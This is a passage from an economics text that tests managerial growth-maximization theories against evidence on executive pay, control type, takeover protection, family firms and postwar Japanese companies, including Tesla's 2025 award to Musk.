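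Harford and Li found that at firms with strong boards, poor performance after a merger still reduced the chief executive's pay. One sign of a strong board is a high proportion of directors who joined before the chief executive and therefore do not owe him their seats. *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes* (2021) cites a similar result by Yaniv Grinstein and Paul Hribar, who found that from 1993 to 1999 more powerful chief executives received larger bonuses for completing deals, regardless of the deals' quality.

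Harford and Li also found that boards did not reward chief executives for major capital expenditure. This fits poorly with Marris's theory, in which managers expand the firm mostly by reinvesting profit in new products and capacity. If only acquisitions bring higher pay, the financial motive explains growth by acquisition much better than internal growth. Managers may still want internal growth for other reasons, such as the promotion prospects that Galbraith stressed.

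A second paper by Bebchuk and Grinstein, *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, measured expansion more broadly. They ranked companies by how much each had increased its number of shares over the previous three years, which companies often do to pay for acquisitions. After allowing for past share performance, they found that chief executives of companies in the top quarter received about a third more than those in the bottom quarter. Part of this difference may arise because a company with excellent prospects has good reason both to issue shares and to pay its chief executive more, and its past returns will not fully reflect those prospects.

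### How shares and options changed the incentive

Suppose the growth-maximizing firm in Marris's model has capital of $1 billion, and its chief executive earns $2 million a year, with pay that rises with the cube root of the firm's size. If its managers raise growth from 2.25 to 6 per cent, the firm's value falls by $175 million, which costs the chief executive about $570,000 at Jensen and Murphy's rate.

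If the board measures size by capital, the extra growth raises his pay over the next ten years by an amount worth about $760,000 today, at a 10 per cent discount rate, so he gains from the policy. If the board measures size by market value, his pay is lower for the first four years because the share price has fallen, and the ten-year increase is worth only about $85,000. This calculation is rough, partly because the $3.25 estimate already includes some changes in pay. But it shows that an executive gains much less from growth that investors dislike when his pay follows market value, which predicts pay better than sales does.

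A larger shareholding can also remove the incentive. If the same chief executive owned 1 per cent of the firm, the fall in its value would cost him $1.75 million, more than twice what he could gain in pay. A stake of about 0.4 per cent would cancel the gain. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *CEO Incentives*, recommended that chief executives own substantial equity and that boards tie cash pay closely to performance and dismiss poor performers more readily. A later note on the article reports that companies had largely adopted the recommendations on equity and dismissal.

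Some evidence suggests that paying executives in stock restrains expansion. Bliss and Rosen found that bank chief executives with more stock-based pay were less likely to make an acquisition. However, banks did not assign this pay at random. A board that disliked acquisitions might have preferred both a cautious chief executive and stock-based pay.

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price set today. Unlike a shareholder, the option holder normally receives no dividends in the meantime. In the example, suppose the share price is 100 before the managers choose a policy.

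| Growth policy | Price at once | Price after ten years | Gain on an option to buy at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 6% | 86 | 154 | 54 |

The faster policy more than doubles the gain on the option, even though it makes the shareholders poorer. The share price rises faster because the firm keeps money it would otherwise have paid out. An executive with options therefore has a reason to choose a high retention ratio even where an executive with ordinary shares would not. Boards can correct for this by adjusting the option price for dividends. In their paper on expansion, Bebchuk and Grinstein found a similar pattern in pay generally. Later pay was related only to the part of shareholders' returns that companies had not distributed as dividends.

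Equity also protects shareholders only if boards do not compensate executives for their losses. After the acquisitions that Harford and Li studied, chief executives' wealth still rose with the share price but no longer fell with it. An executive in this position can make a large, risky acquisition and leave most of the risk to shareholders.

Jensen, Murphy and Wruck argue that managers who try to meet or beat analysts' earnings forecasts erode the integrity of their organizations and destroy value. If a company's share price is high because investors expect rapid growth, its executives may keep expanding after the good projects have run out to avoid disappointing those investors. Stock-based pay would then encourage growth at the owners' long-run expense, even if the executives had no interest in size for its own sake.

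### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

In 2025 the car maker Tesla offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, an award worth up to 12 per cent of the company. Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it had to retain and motivate him to create "staggering amounts of shareholder value". Over 75 per cent of the shares voted on 6 November supported the award (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). The two main firms that advise investors on such votes had opposed it. One of them, Glass Lewis (2025), said it would reduce the other shareholders' portion of the company too much.

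Musk received about 424 million restricted shares in twelve equal parts, according to his regulatory filing, reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *Elon Musk* (2025). To earn each part, he has to reach one target for Tesla's market value and another for its products or earnings. According to a press article that Tesla included in a filing, the full award would require market value to rise from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and profit to more than 24 times its 2024 level. Tesla would also have to have a million autonomous taxis in service and deliver a million robots.

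The vehicle target is much easier. Tesla would have to sell an average of 1.2 million vehicles a year through 2035, fewer than the roughly 1.8 million it delivered in 2024, so Musk could meet it even if car sales shrank. Unlike his 2018 award, this one has no revenue target, so it would be of little use to a chief executive who simply wanted higher sales.

The award's market-value targets do not guarantee shareholders a good return, however. The lowest is $2 trillion. If Tesla took the full ten years to grow from $1 trillion to that value, without paying dividends or issuing shares, shareholders would earn about 7 per cent a year. If they required 10 per cent, Tesla would have to reach $2.6 trillion. Musk could therefore earn the first two parts of the award, at $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion, while shareholders earned less than they could elsewhere. The top target is far more demanding, requiring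 a return of about 24 per cent a year over the same period.

A factory that never recovers its cost can also help Musk meet the earnings targets, because they use profit before interest and depreciation. The market-value targets discourage such investments if investors recognize the waste. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, said in the article that Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals."

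The award still stood in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that it was worth $132.3 billion when granted and that Musk unlocked none of it in 2025. The rest of the $158.36 billion was an interim award of $26.06 billion, which Tesla had promised as a replacement for his 2018 options and which later became void. The Delaware Supreme Court restored those options on 19 December 2025, after a lower court had cancelled them. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package* explains that the judges found cancellation an improper remedy but left in place the lower court's rulings that the defendants were liable.

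Musk differs from the managers Baumol and Marris described because he already owned about 12.4 per cent of Tesla. If the company lost $1,000 of value, he would lose about $124, compared with $3.25 for Jensen and Murphy's typical chief executive. But Dawn's *US court restores Elon Musk's Tesla pay package* reports him as saying that his main concern is control over the company, which fits Marris's emphasis on security. Exercising all the 2018 options would raise his stake to 18.1 per cent, just short of Means's usual threshold for control of about 20 per cent, and the 2025 award could take him well past it.

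## Do manager-controlled firms grow faster and earn less than owner-controlled ones?

Marris's model implies that if managers gain from size, companies without a strong owner will grow faster and earn a lower return on their capital than companies with one. These predictions need separate tests, because companies whose managers are careless or overpay their staff will also earn low returns. Only faster growth would show that managers use their freedom in the way Marris described, yet most researchers have compared only profits.

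### Deciding who controls a company

The simplest way to classify a company is to count it as manager-controlled if its largest shareholder's share of the votes is below a cut-off. If the largest shareholders of four companies hold 3, 7, 12 and 25 per cent, managers control one of the four with a cut-off of 5 per cent, two with 10 per cent and three with 20 per cent. Berle and Means usually used about 20 per cent, and Robert Larner used 10 per cent when he repeated their count for 1963.

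In *The Effect of Separation of Ownership and Control*, Monsen, Chiu and Cooley (1968) called a company manager-controlled only if no block of shares exceeded 5 per cent. They called it owner-controlled only if a shareholder held at least 20 per cent, or held at least 10 per cent and took an active part. They left out companies that met neither definition, which sharpens the contrast but makes the sample less typical of large companies. Berardi and Marcelletti (2017) studied the growth of companies in the euro area and used an even stricter marker of concentrated ownership, an ultimate owner with more than 50 per cent.

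Other researchers combined several signs of control. The British economist Philip Sargant Florence considered the combined size of the twenty largest holdings, whether they belonged to individuals or institutions, and how many directors were among the holders. Some firms were still hard to classify. Holl (1984), in *The Separation Thesis and Capital Market Constraints*, lists Reckitt & Sons, whose twenty largest shareholders held 18.5 per cent in 1951. This was below Florence's 20 per cent threshold, so the company counted as manager-controlled. But individuals owned most of those shares, two of the six directors were among the twenty, and Holl saw strong evidence of owner control.

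A fixed cut-off also ignores how the other shares are spread. Suppose one shareholder has 10 per cent and ten others have 9 per cent each. If the others vote at random, the largest shareholder is on the winning side 62 per cent of the time. If 900 people hold the other 90 per cent equally, the largest shareholder wins almost every vote. Cubbin and Leech, in *On the size of a Controlling Share-holding*, complained that researchers had used very different criteria for control and even disagreed about what "owner-controlled" meant.

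### The early comparisons

The table gives the results of five early studies, as Holl summarized them. The studies are by Monsen and his colleagues, David Kamerschen, Larner, Holl, and Radice (*Control Type, Profitability and Growth in Large Firms*, 1970).

| Study | Companies | Profit under owner control | Growth under owner control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsen and colleagues | 72 American, 1952–63 | Higher | Not compared |
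| Kamerschen (1968) | 47 American | Higher | Not compared |
| Larner (1970) | Up to 187 American, 1956–62 | Higher | Not compared |
| Radice | 89 British, 1957–67 | Higher | Faster |
| Holl | 183 British, 1948–60 | Higher, not significant | Slower, not significant |

Monsen and his colleagues found the largest difference, with owner-controlled companies earning 12.8 per cent a year on shareholders' equity and manager-controlled ones 7.3 per cent. The other American results were weaker. Kamerschen concluded that control made no significant difference to profit, because he used a test that allowed for either group earning more. Holl counted the same result as significant because the theory predicts which group will earn more. Larner found a difference but thought that large companies had departed only slightly from profit maximization.

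Radice's study is the hardest to reconcile with Marris's theory. The owner-controlled companies in Radice's British sample earned more, as the theory predicts, but they also grew faster. A few years later, John Child also reported faster growth under owner control in another British sample.

Even if the managers in Radice's sample were maximizing growth, the owner-controlled companies could still have grown faster and earned more, provided that they had better products. In the worked example of Marris's model, a firm that could earn 14.5 per cent without growing would maximize its value by growing at about 6.8 per cent and earning 12.2 per cent. Both figures are higher than the growth-maximizing firm's 6 per cent growth and 10.2 per cent return.

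But this defense of Marris also removes some of the evidence for his theory. If owner-controlled companies have better opportunities, their higher profits no longer show that managers of other companies sacrifice profit for growth.

Holl's results show how much such comparisons depend on which companies are chosen. In his full sample, the 127 manager-controlled companies grew faster than the 56 owner-controlled ones, and their profits varied less from year to year. Both differences were statistically significant, but when Holl used them to guess which companies had a controlling owner, he got about 40 per cent wrong. When he compared companies in the same industry, the differences were no longer significant. He then matched the 20 clearest cases of owner control with manager-controlled companies, and the owner-controlled companies grew faster on average, though not significantly.

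### What the studies add up to

Holl also collected the other studies published up to 1983. Owner-controlled companies earned more in 17 of the 20 studies that reported which group did better. If control made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 780 times. However, five of the 17 used data from John Palmer's American sample. Counting those five as one leaves 13 of 16, which would happen by chance about once in 94 times. Journals may also have been more willing to publish studies that found a difference.

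Some studies measured profit by shareholders' returns from dividends and share price gains. This is a poor test because share prices already reflect any known growth policy. The return on the company's capital is more informative, though it depends on accounting rules.

The six studies that reported which companies grew faster split evenly between manager-controlled and owner-controlled ones. None found significantly faster growth in manager-controlled companies after adjusting for industry. Florence found that owner-controlled companies paid out more of their profit as dividends, as one would expect if managers elsewhere kept it for expansion. William McEachern found the opposite in American chemical, drug and oil companies, possibly because rich owners who pay high income taxes prefer a rising share price to a dividend.

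McEachern separated companies whose managers were the dominant owners from those where a dominant outside owner employed the managers. The owner-managed companies grew significantly faster. Salaried managers are therefore not the only ones who favor expansion, and an outside owner may restrain growth more than a manager who owns the firm.

Who controlled a company seemed to matter most where competition was weak. Palmer found that owner-controlled companies earned significantly more than manager-controlled ones only when both had a high degree of monopoly power, and James Bothwell found much the same in industries that were hard to enter. This supports Machlup's view that managers have discretion only when competition leaves them profit to spare.

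A later British study, *Ownership Structure, Control Type Classifications and the Performance of Large British Companies* (Leech and Leahy, 1991), found no clear support for the managerial theories. It compared growth, profit margins, returns on capital, valuation ratios and directors' pay at 470 listed companies, and classified control both by a fixed percentage of shares and by a measure that accounts for how the other shares are spread. A crude percentage cut-off is therefore unlikely to be the only reason earlier researchers failed to find faster growth in manager-controlled firms.

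### Owners choose how concentrated to be

Demsetz and Lehn (1985) raised a more basic objection in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*. They argued that shareholders can keep a large block or sell to many small investors, and tend to choose whichever suits the company. Owner-controlled and manager-controlled firms will then tend to be different kinds of business, so differences in their growth or profit may not come from who controls them.

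Scattered shareholders supervise managers poorly because whoever does the work gets only a small part of the benefit. A large shareholder gets more of it, but a large block of shares in a big company is expensive and ties up its holder's wealth in one business. Large shareholders gain more from close supervision when prices and technology change often, because outsiders then find it hard to tell bad management from bad luck.

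The ownership of 511 large American companies fitted this account. The five largest shareholders held about 25 per cent of the shares on average, with a range of 1 to 87 per cent. They held more where profits were unstable, and less in larger companies and in regulated utilities. Demsetz and Lehn compared ownership with average accounting profit from 1976 to 1980 and found no significant relationship. They concluded that the data "lend no support to the Berle-Means thesis."

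This conclusion is too strong if their own argument is right. Suppose an electricity company with scattered owners and an electronics company with one dominant owner both earn 10 per cent. The electronics company might earn only 7 per cent if its dominant owner sold out to thousands of investors. Managers could therefore seriously reduce profits wherever supervision was weak, even though ownership and profit were unrelated across companies. The finding does rule out a simple link between scattered ownership and low profit.

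Dominant owners do not always want the highest profit. Families held unusually large stakes in newspapers and broadcasters, perhaps because they enjoyed influencing public opinion. When Walt Disney died, his company's share price rose by 25 per cent. Investors had allegedly objected to his keeping its films off television. So when manager-controlled companies are compared with owner-controlled ones, they are not necessarily being compared with companies that maximize value.

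Villalonga and Amit (2010) found further evidence that the type of owner depends on the business. Families were more likely to keep control where a company could be efficient at a small scale, where employees needed close monitoring, and where investments took a long time to pay off. But other large individual shareholders and families that had not founded the company tended to keep control when they could benefit at the other shareholders' expense. An ownership structure can therefore suit the person in control without maximizing the company's value.

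### Cash that owners would rather receive

Michael Jensen's 1986 article on free cash flow shifted attention from who owns a company to what its managers do with spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has paid for every project that earns at least the owners' required return. If a company has 100 in cash and can put only 40 into such projects, the other 60 is free cash flow. Managers who invest that 60 at a lower return may still raise profit, but the owners would be better off receiving it as a dividend.

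Jensen thought the danger was greatest in companies with a lot of cash and few good opportunities to invest it. His main example was the American oil industry after the price increases of the 1970s. The companies kept spending heavily on exploration although the returns were poor, and some bought businesses they knew little about, as Mobil did when it bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen recommended more debt, because managers who must use cash to pay interest cannot spend it on expansion.

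High cash flow and high investment can both result from good business prospects, so finding them together is weak evidence about managers' motives. In a 1994 paper, Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits, cash that was unrelated to their prospects. Managers generally kept the money in the company instead of distributing it. The researchers concluded that managers wanted above all to keep their companies independent, with themselves in charge. This resembles the desire for security that Marris attributed to managers, though eleven companies are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

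Another approach is to measure what companies earn on the money they reinvest. In 1970 Baumol and three colleagues estimated returns of 3.0 to 4.6 per cent on retained earnings, compared with 14.5 to 20.8 per cent on money raised by selling shares. The gap partly reflects which companies sell shares, because a company has to convince outsiders that its projects are good before they will buy.

Dennis Mueller, who proposed the life-cycle version of Marris's theory, found with Henry Grabowski in 1975 that mature companies earned less on reinvested funds than younger ones did. His later studies used stock market values. If a company invests 100 and its market value then rises by 70, after allowing for the depreciation of its older assets, investors expect the new projects to earn only 70 per cent of the return they require, or 7 per cent if they require 10. Mueller and Elizabeth Reardon used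 this method in 1993 to show that American companies generally earned less on their investments than shareholders could have earned elsewhere.

Klaus Gugler, Mueller and Burcin Yurtoglu extended the method in 2004 to more than 19,000 companies in 61 countries. Companies in countries with English-origin legal systems earned at least their cost of capital on average, while those in civil-law countries earned less. Gugler and his coauthors attributed the difference to how well the law protects shareholders. The result for American companies was therefore better than in 1993, which fits Wood's view that shareholders have gained power since the 1970s.

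These results, like Hiller's estimates, are better evidence for Marris's theory than a comparison of average profits, though over-optimistic or careless managers could also have produced them. They fit the theory best in mature companies with plenty of cash.

### When managers need not fear a takeover

If the threat of takeover restrains growth, removing it should make managers expand their firms. American state laws of the 1980s provided a test by making it harder for a raider who had bought a company's shares to combine it with his own business without the board's consent. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used data on individual plants to see how managers responded.

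The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their plants were. Two factories in the same town could therefore share a local economy while only one belonged to a company that had gained protection. The researchers could compare such plants to separate the effects of a law from those of a regional boom or recession.

The protected companies did not expand as Marris's model predicts. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that many managers prefer a quiet life, avoiding both unpleasant closures and the effort of starting something new.

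This is strong evidence for the profit prediction, because owners did not choose the change in protection company by company. It counts against the growth prediction for new plants, but it does not show whether managers bought other companies, the kind of expansion that the evidence on pay showed was most clearly rewarded. Managers who refuse to close unprofitable plants also keep a company larger than its owners would like, even if it does not grow.

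Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that these laws are a less clean test than they appear. Many companies already had other defences against takeover, and court rulings changed how much protection each law gave. Some companies counted as newly protected may therefore have gained little protection.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied the same kind of law in 2010 and found that profitability fell only in industries with weak competition. Wages and overhead costs also rose in those industries, which again suggests a quiet life. In competitive industries the laws had no significant effect. By following companies through a change in the law, they reached the same finding about monopoly power that Palmer had based on a simple comparison of companies.

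### Private companies and listed ones

Private companies usually have only a few owners, who often run them, while companies listed on a stock exchange more often have scattered shareholders. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared private and listed American companies of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less than the private ones and responded less when their investment opportunities improved.

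The researchers attributed the gap to short-termism, the tendency to give up worthwhile investments because they would reduce near-term earnings. The gap was widest in industries where share prices reacted most strongly to earnings news, which supports their explanation. This pattern would be surprising if managers of listed companies mainly wanted growth.

Low investment by listed companies need not be a mistake, since owners of private companies may invest too much. Private companies also differ from listed ones in ways that size and industry do not capture. In 2016, Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found the opposite pattern in American natural gas production, where listed producers responded more strongly to price changes. Drilling is expensive, and listed companies can raise money more easily. Short-termism is therefore a more plausible explanation for low investment where earnings news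 moves share prices and access to outside finance is not the main obstacle.

### Founders and their heirs

Family companies show why "owner-controlled" is too broad a category. In *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit studied Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000. Family ownership raised a company's value only when the founder was chief executive or was chairman with a hired chief executive. When a descendant was chief executive, the company was worth less.

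Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in 2009 that large listed American companies led by their founders invested more in research and plant than companies led by successors. The founder-led companies' shares also performed better, and this does not seem to be the result of slower growth. Radice similarly found that owner-controlled companies earned more and grew faster. A founder who owns much of the company and still has good projects can expand quickly without harming the other shareholders.

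A firm's success may also explain why its founder has stayed. BI Norwegian Business School notes that family companies generally outperform others in Norway, but that a highly profitable company can finance itself without the family selling shares. Profit would then preserve family ownership rather than result from it.

Morten Bennedsen and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2007 study of Danish companies. A departing chief executive was more likely to hand over to a relative if his first child was a boy, and a child's sex should not otherwise affect a company's prospects. Using this difference, Bennedsen's team estimated that appointing a relative instead of an outsider reduced the return on assets by at least four percentage points. Owners of these companies would have earned more if they had handed day-to-day management to a professional.

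Older evidence also suggests that the same result does not hold everywhere. *Was Marshall Right?* finds no relationship between directors' shareholdings and performance in British public companies before the First World War. Its title refers to Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that most shareholders of such companies were almost powerless.

### Empire-building, the quiet life and short-termism

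There is moderate support for the prediction that manager-controlled firms earn less than owner-controlled ones, mainly where competition is weak or managers have gained protection from takeover. Manager-controlled firms do not grow faster as a group. Excessive growth is not necessarily rare, though, because other managers fail their owners by growing too slowly, which can offset it in the average.

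Suppose a third of manager-controlled companies grow three percentage points a year faster than their owners want. Another third grow two points slower than their owners want because their managers want a quiet life, and the rest grow one point slower because their managers are protecting this year's earnings. Average growth is then what the owners want, although every company is worth less than it could be.

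Of the three explanations, empire-building fits best for acquisitions and for mature companies with more cash than good projects. Such companies may still grow more slowly than younger firms, so an economist looking for excessive growth should compare what a company invests with what its remaining opportunities justify.

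## Did postwar Japanese companies put market share before profit?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Japan came closer than any other economy to being made up of growth-maximizing firms. Shareholders had little influence over most large companies, and nearly everyone with power inside a company had reasons to want it larger. When researchers asked executives about their goals, the Japanese ranked market share slightly above return on investment. Whether their companies grew faster than was good for shareholders is less clear, because capital may have been cheap enough to justify much of the expansion.

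### Shareholders with other interests

After the Second World War, the American occupation broke up Japan's family-controlled business groups and sold their shares to the public. Individuals held about 69 per cent of listed shares in 1949 but less than a quarter by the late 1980s. Banks, insurers and other companies had bought most of the rest, and many of their stakes were cross-shareholdings, in which two companies hold each other's shares to strengthen a business relationship.

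Marris's takeover constraint hardly applied to Japanese companies protected by friendly shareholders. If two companies each issue ¥10 billion of new shares and sell them to each other, neither has any more cash than before, but each gains a friendly shareholder. If such shareholders hold 60 per cent of a company's votes, a raider who buys all the remaining shares still cannot replace the managers. In 1989 the American investor T. Boone Pickens bought about 20 per cent of Koito Manufacturing, which made car lamps. He held more shares than Toyota, Koito's main customer, but never got a seat on the board.

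Cross-shareholders could even gain from growth that hurt shareholders as a group. Suppose a steelmaker owns 2 per cent of a carmaker, whose managers sacrifice ¥100 million of the company's value to make more cars. The steelmaker loses ¥2 million as a shareholder. But if the carmaker buys another ¥50 million of steel and the steelmaker makes a 10 per cent profit on it, the steelmaker gains ¥5 million as a supplier.

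The main bank was a company's largest lender and usually also one of its shareholders. Its loans let the company expand faster than its profit alone allowed, and by the mid-1970s Japanese manufacturers financed roughly four-fifths of their assets with debt. The bank also made expansion less risky because it often rescued clients in trouble. When Mazda nearly failed in the 1970s, Sumitomo Bank kept lending and sent its own executives to help run the company. Managers who expanded too much could therefore lose their independence even if the company survived.

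Boards offered little resistance because most directors were employees who had worked their way up and owed their seats to the president they were supposed to supervise. A directorship was also the last promotion of a successful career, so boards became very large. Toyota had 58 directors before it cut the number in 2003.

### Posts for people who stay

Large Japanese companies hired most of their regular staff straight from school or university and expected to keep them until retirement. Pay and rank rose with years of service, so a company that stopped growing soon had too few senior posts for the people who expected them.

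Suppose a company hires people at 22, keeps them all until 60, promotes strictly by seniority, and has management posts for a fifth of its staff. If the workforce has stayed the same size, employees become managers at about 52. If it has long been growing at 6 per cent a year, there are far fewer old employees than young ones, and people become managers at about 43. Galbraith's point that growth improves the chances of promotion therefore applied especially strongly in Japan.

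Long-term employment also made wages close to a fixed cost. Suppose a product takes 50 of materials and 40 of labour to make. A company that can dismiss workers loses money on any sale below 90, but one that has to pay them anyway gains from any sale above 50. Managers who cared only about the company's value would then also cut prices in a slump to keep the factory busy, so low prices alone do not show that Japanese managers wanted growth for its own sake.

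### The 1980 survey

In 1980, Tadao Kagono, Ikujiro Nonaka and colleagues surveyed executives at 291 large industrial companies in Japan and 227 in the United States. They published the results in English in *Strategic vs. Evolutionary Management* (1985). The executives chose their three most important goals from a list of nine. The top goal received 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. The table shows the average scores for four of the goals.

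| Goal | Japanese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 1.43 | 0.73 |
| Return on investment | 1.24 | 2.43 |
| Share of new products in sales | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| Higher share price | 0.02 | 1.14 |

The Japanese executives narrowly ranked market share first. They differed more sharply from American executives on the share price, which the Americans ranked second. The Japanese score for share price was 0.02 across 291 companies, or about six points in total, which two executives could have produced by ranking it first.

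The survey recorded what executives said, and Americans may have felt more pressure to mention shareholders. Executives may also value market share because they expect it to bring profit later, as the consultants James Abegglen and George Stalk argued in *Kaisha* (1985). In their account, the company that expands fastest in a rapidly growing market gains experience and scale, its costs fall below its rivals', and it uses the resulting profit to expand again. If a company grows at 10 per cent a year while its market grows at 15 per cent, a 30 per cent share will fall to 19 per cent in ten years. Managers who accepted this decline in order to pay higher dividends could end up with neither growth nor profit.

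Hiroyuki Odagiri, who extended Marris's model, developed the argument for Japan in *Growth through Competition, Competition through Growth* (1992). Managers who want growth are reluctant to share a market quietly with their rivals. Japanese managers also found it hard to buy other companies, because friendly shareholders would not sell and workforces hired for life were difficult to merge. They therefore had to expand by taking customers from rivals or developing new products, and the rivals had to respond in kind. Odagiri thought this competition made Japanese industry more efficient and the economy grow faster. Shareholders may have gained little, since, as Machlup noted, competition removes the spare profit that gives managers their freedom.

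### The motorcycle war

Abegglen and Stalk's best-known example is the Japanese motorcycle industry. In the mid-1950s Honda's main rival was Tohatsu, which had a higher profit margin and less debt. Honda borrowed heavily and expanded faster, and Tohatsu went bankrupt in 1964.

By 1981, Honda had put much of its effort into cars, and Yamaha had almost caught up with it in motorcycles. Yamaha then opened a large factory that would have made it the world's biggest producer. Honda responded with dozens of new models and price cuts, and the most popular motorcycles sold for over a third less. Within about a year and a half, Honda's share of the Japanese market rose from 38 to 43 per cent and Yamaha's fell from 37 to 23. Yamaha made heavy losses, and its president publicly conceded defeat in 1983.

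Price cuts on this scale wipe out any ordinary profit margin. If a motorcycle cost 90 to make and its price fell from 100 to 67, a maker that bore the whole cut would lose 23 on each one. To break even, it would have to reduce its unit cost by about a quarter.

Yamaha's factory looks like growth at the owners' expense, though its managers may have underestimated Honda. Honda's motives are harder to judge. It gained only five points of market share, while the other makers together gained nine. But a company that shows it will fight for its position may deter the next challenger, and could earn back the cost of the war over many years.

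### Were managers free to ignore profit?

If main banks had encouraged growth at the expense of profit, companies with close bank ties should have grown faster than others. David Weinstein and Yishay Yafeh tested this in *On the costs of a bank-centered financial system* (1998). When access to capital markets was limited, close ties gave companies more capital, but these companies were no more profitable and did not grow faster. They also had a higher cost of capital than similar companies. The banks thus took most of the benefit. Weinstein and Yafeh inferred from the slow growth that the banks discouraged risky but profitable projects.

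This makes sense for a lender, which loses money if a project fails but earns only the agreed interest if it succeeds. Some of the low profit at bank-tied companies was therefore money that went to the bank, rather than profit given up to gain market share. However, Weinstein and Yafeh compared Japanese companies with one another, so they could not tell whether Japanese companies in general were too eager to grow.

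Steven Kaplan's evidence challenges the idea that Japanese managers could neglect shareholders. In *Top Executive Rewards and Firm Performance* (1994), Kaplan compared executives at the largest Japanese and American companies. He found that executives' pay and risk of losing their jobs depended on earnings and stock returns to a generally similar degree in both countries. Sales performance also mattered in Japan, but less, whereas Baumol's theory suggests it should matter most.

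Still, we would also expect a strong response to losses if managers wanted growth but had to earn a minimum profit. The 1992 working-paper version of *Top Executive Rewards and Firm Performance* reported that executive turnover in Japan was particularly sensitive to low earnings. Managers who lose their jobs for making losses, but gain little by raising a decent profit to an excellent one, have reason to spend the difference on expansion. The similarity to the United States is also only weak evidence that Japanese managers put profit first, because American chief executives bore a tiny fraction of the losses they caused shareholders. Kaplan's results therefore rule out the possibility that profit did not matter in Japan, but not the possibility that managers pursued growth once they had earned an acceptable profit.

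### Cheap capital and cautious accounts

Japanese companies could have grown fast and earned low returns while still maximizing value if their owners and lenders required a lower return. In the worked example of Marris's model, if owners required 8.5 per cent instead of 10, the value-maximizing firm would grow at 7 per cent instead of 2.25 and earn 9.55 per cent on its capital. It would grow faster and earn less than the original growth-maximizing firm, which grows at 6 per cent and earns 10.2 per cent. The value-maximizing growth rate is unusually sensitive to the required return in this example, but the reasoning holds more generally.

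Economists disagreed about whether capital was cheaper in Japan. Robert McCauley and Steven Zimmer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 1989 that it was, partly because Japanese households saved so much. Carl Kester and Timothy Luehrman disputed this in a 1992 article. Weinstein and Yafeh's finding is consistent with either view, because companies tied to banks could have paid more for capital than other Japanese companies and still less than American ones.

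Accounting also made Japanese profits look low. Tax rules encouraged companies to write off equipment quickly, which reduces reported profit most when a company is growing. Suppose a company's spending on machines has grown by 10 per cent a year and is now 100. If it writes off each machine evenly over ten years, it deducts about 68 from this year's profit. If it writes them off over five years, it deducts about 83, although it has spent the same cash. Kenneth French and James Poterba estimated in 1991 that accounting differences explained about half of the gap between Japanese and American price-earnings ratios, which compare share prices with reported profit.

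### Stagnation after 1990

Share prices began to collapse in 1990 and land prices soon afterwards. Economic growth slowed from about 4 per cent a year in the 1980s to little more than 1 per cent in the 1990s, leaving many companies with too much debt, capacity and staff. This fits Mueller's life-cycle theory, in which a growth policy costs owners little until a company runs out of good projects, after which it costs them a great deal.

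The stagnation does not show that seeking growth was a mistake or caused the slump. The same kinds of managers, boards and banks had been in place during three decades of rapid growth. The collapse in asset prices, a banking crisis and slow population growth would have hurt value-maximizing firms too. But the institutions that protected managers probably did prolong the damage. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found in 2008 that banks had kept lending to effectively insolvent companies, and that healthy companies invested less and created fewer jobs in industries where such borrowers were common.

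The companies' response to the slump is also hard to reconcile with growth maximization. From the late 1990s, Japanese companies as a group saved more than they invested, first repaying debt and later building up cash. Managers who wanted growth above all would have invested the money. Many evidently preferred security once growth had become risky, a preference that resembles the "quiet life" Bertrand and Mullainathan found at American companies protected from takeovers.

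By the 2010s the main problem was low returns with little growth. A March 2026 committee paper from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), *第８回価値創造経営小委員会 事務局資料*, compared large non-financial companies in three regions. The table shows their average return on invested capital and METI's estimate of their cost of capital.

| Region | Return, 2009–13 | Cost, 2009–13 | Return, 2020–24 | Cost, 2020–24 |
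|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| United States | 11.1% | 7.0% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Europe | 9.4% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 7.3% |

On these figures, cheap capital explains little of today's gap. Capital costs about one percentage point less in Japan than in the United States, but Japanese companies earn about six points less on it. METI chose companies that had large sales in 2024, so the sample leaves out companies that failed or shrank before then.

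METI also reports that Japanese companies spent 17.7 per cent of sales on growth investment in fiscal 2023, compared with 29.4 per cent for American ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because METI counts all personnel costs as growth investment. Capital spending alone was 5.1 per cent of sales in Japan and 5.9 per cent in the United States. The gap in research and development spending was larger, at 2.2 per cent in Japan and 4.8 per cent in the United States.

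### Making companies answer to shareholders

Japan introduced a corporate governance code in 2015. Companies must follow its principles or explain why they don't. The Tokyo Stock Exchange went further in March 2023. In *Action to Implement Management that is Conscious of Cost of Capital*, it asked managers of all companies on its two main markets to consider the cost of capital and return on capital "rather than just sales and profit levels", and to publish plans for improvement.

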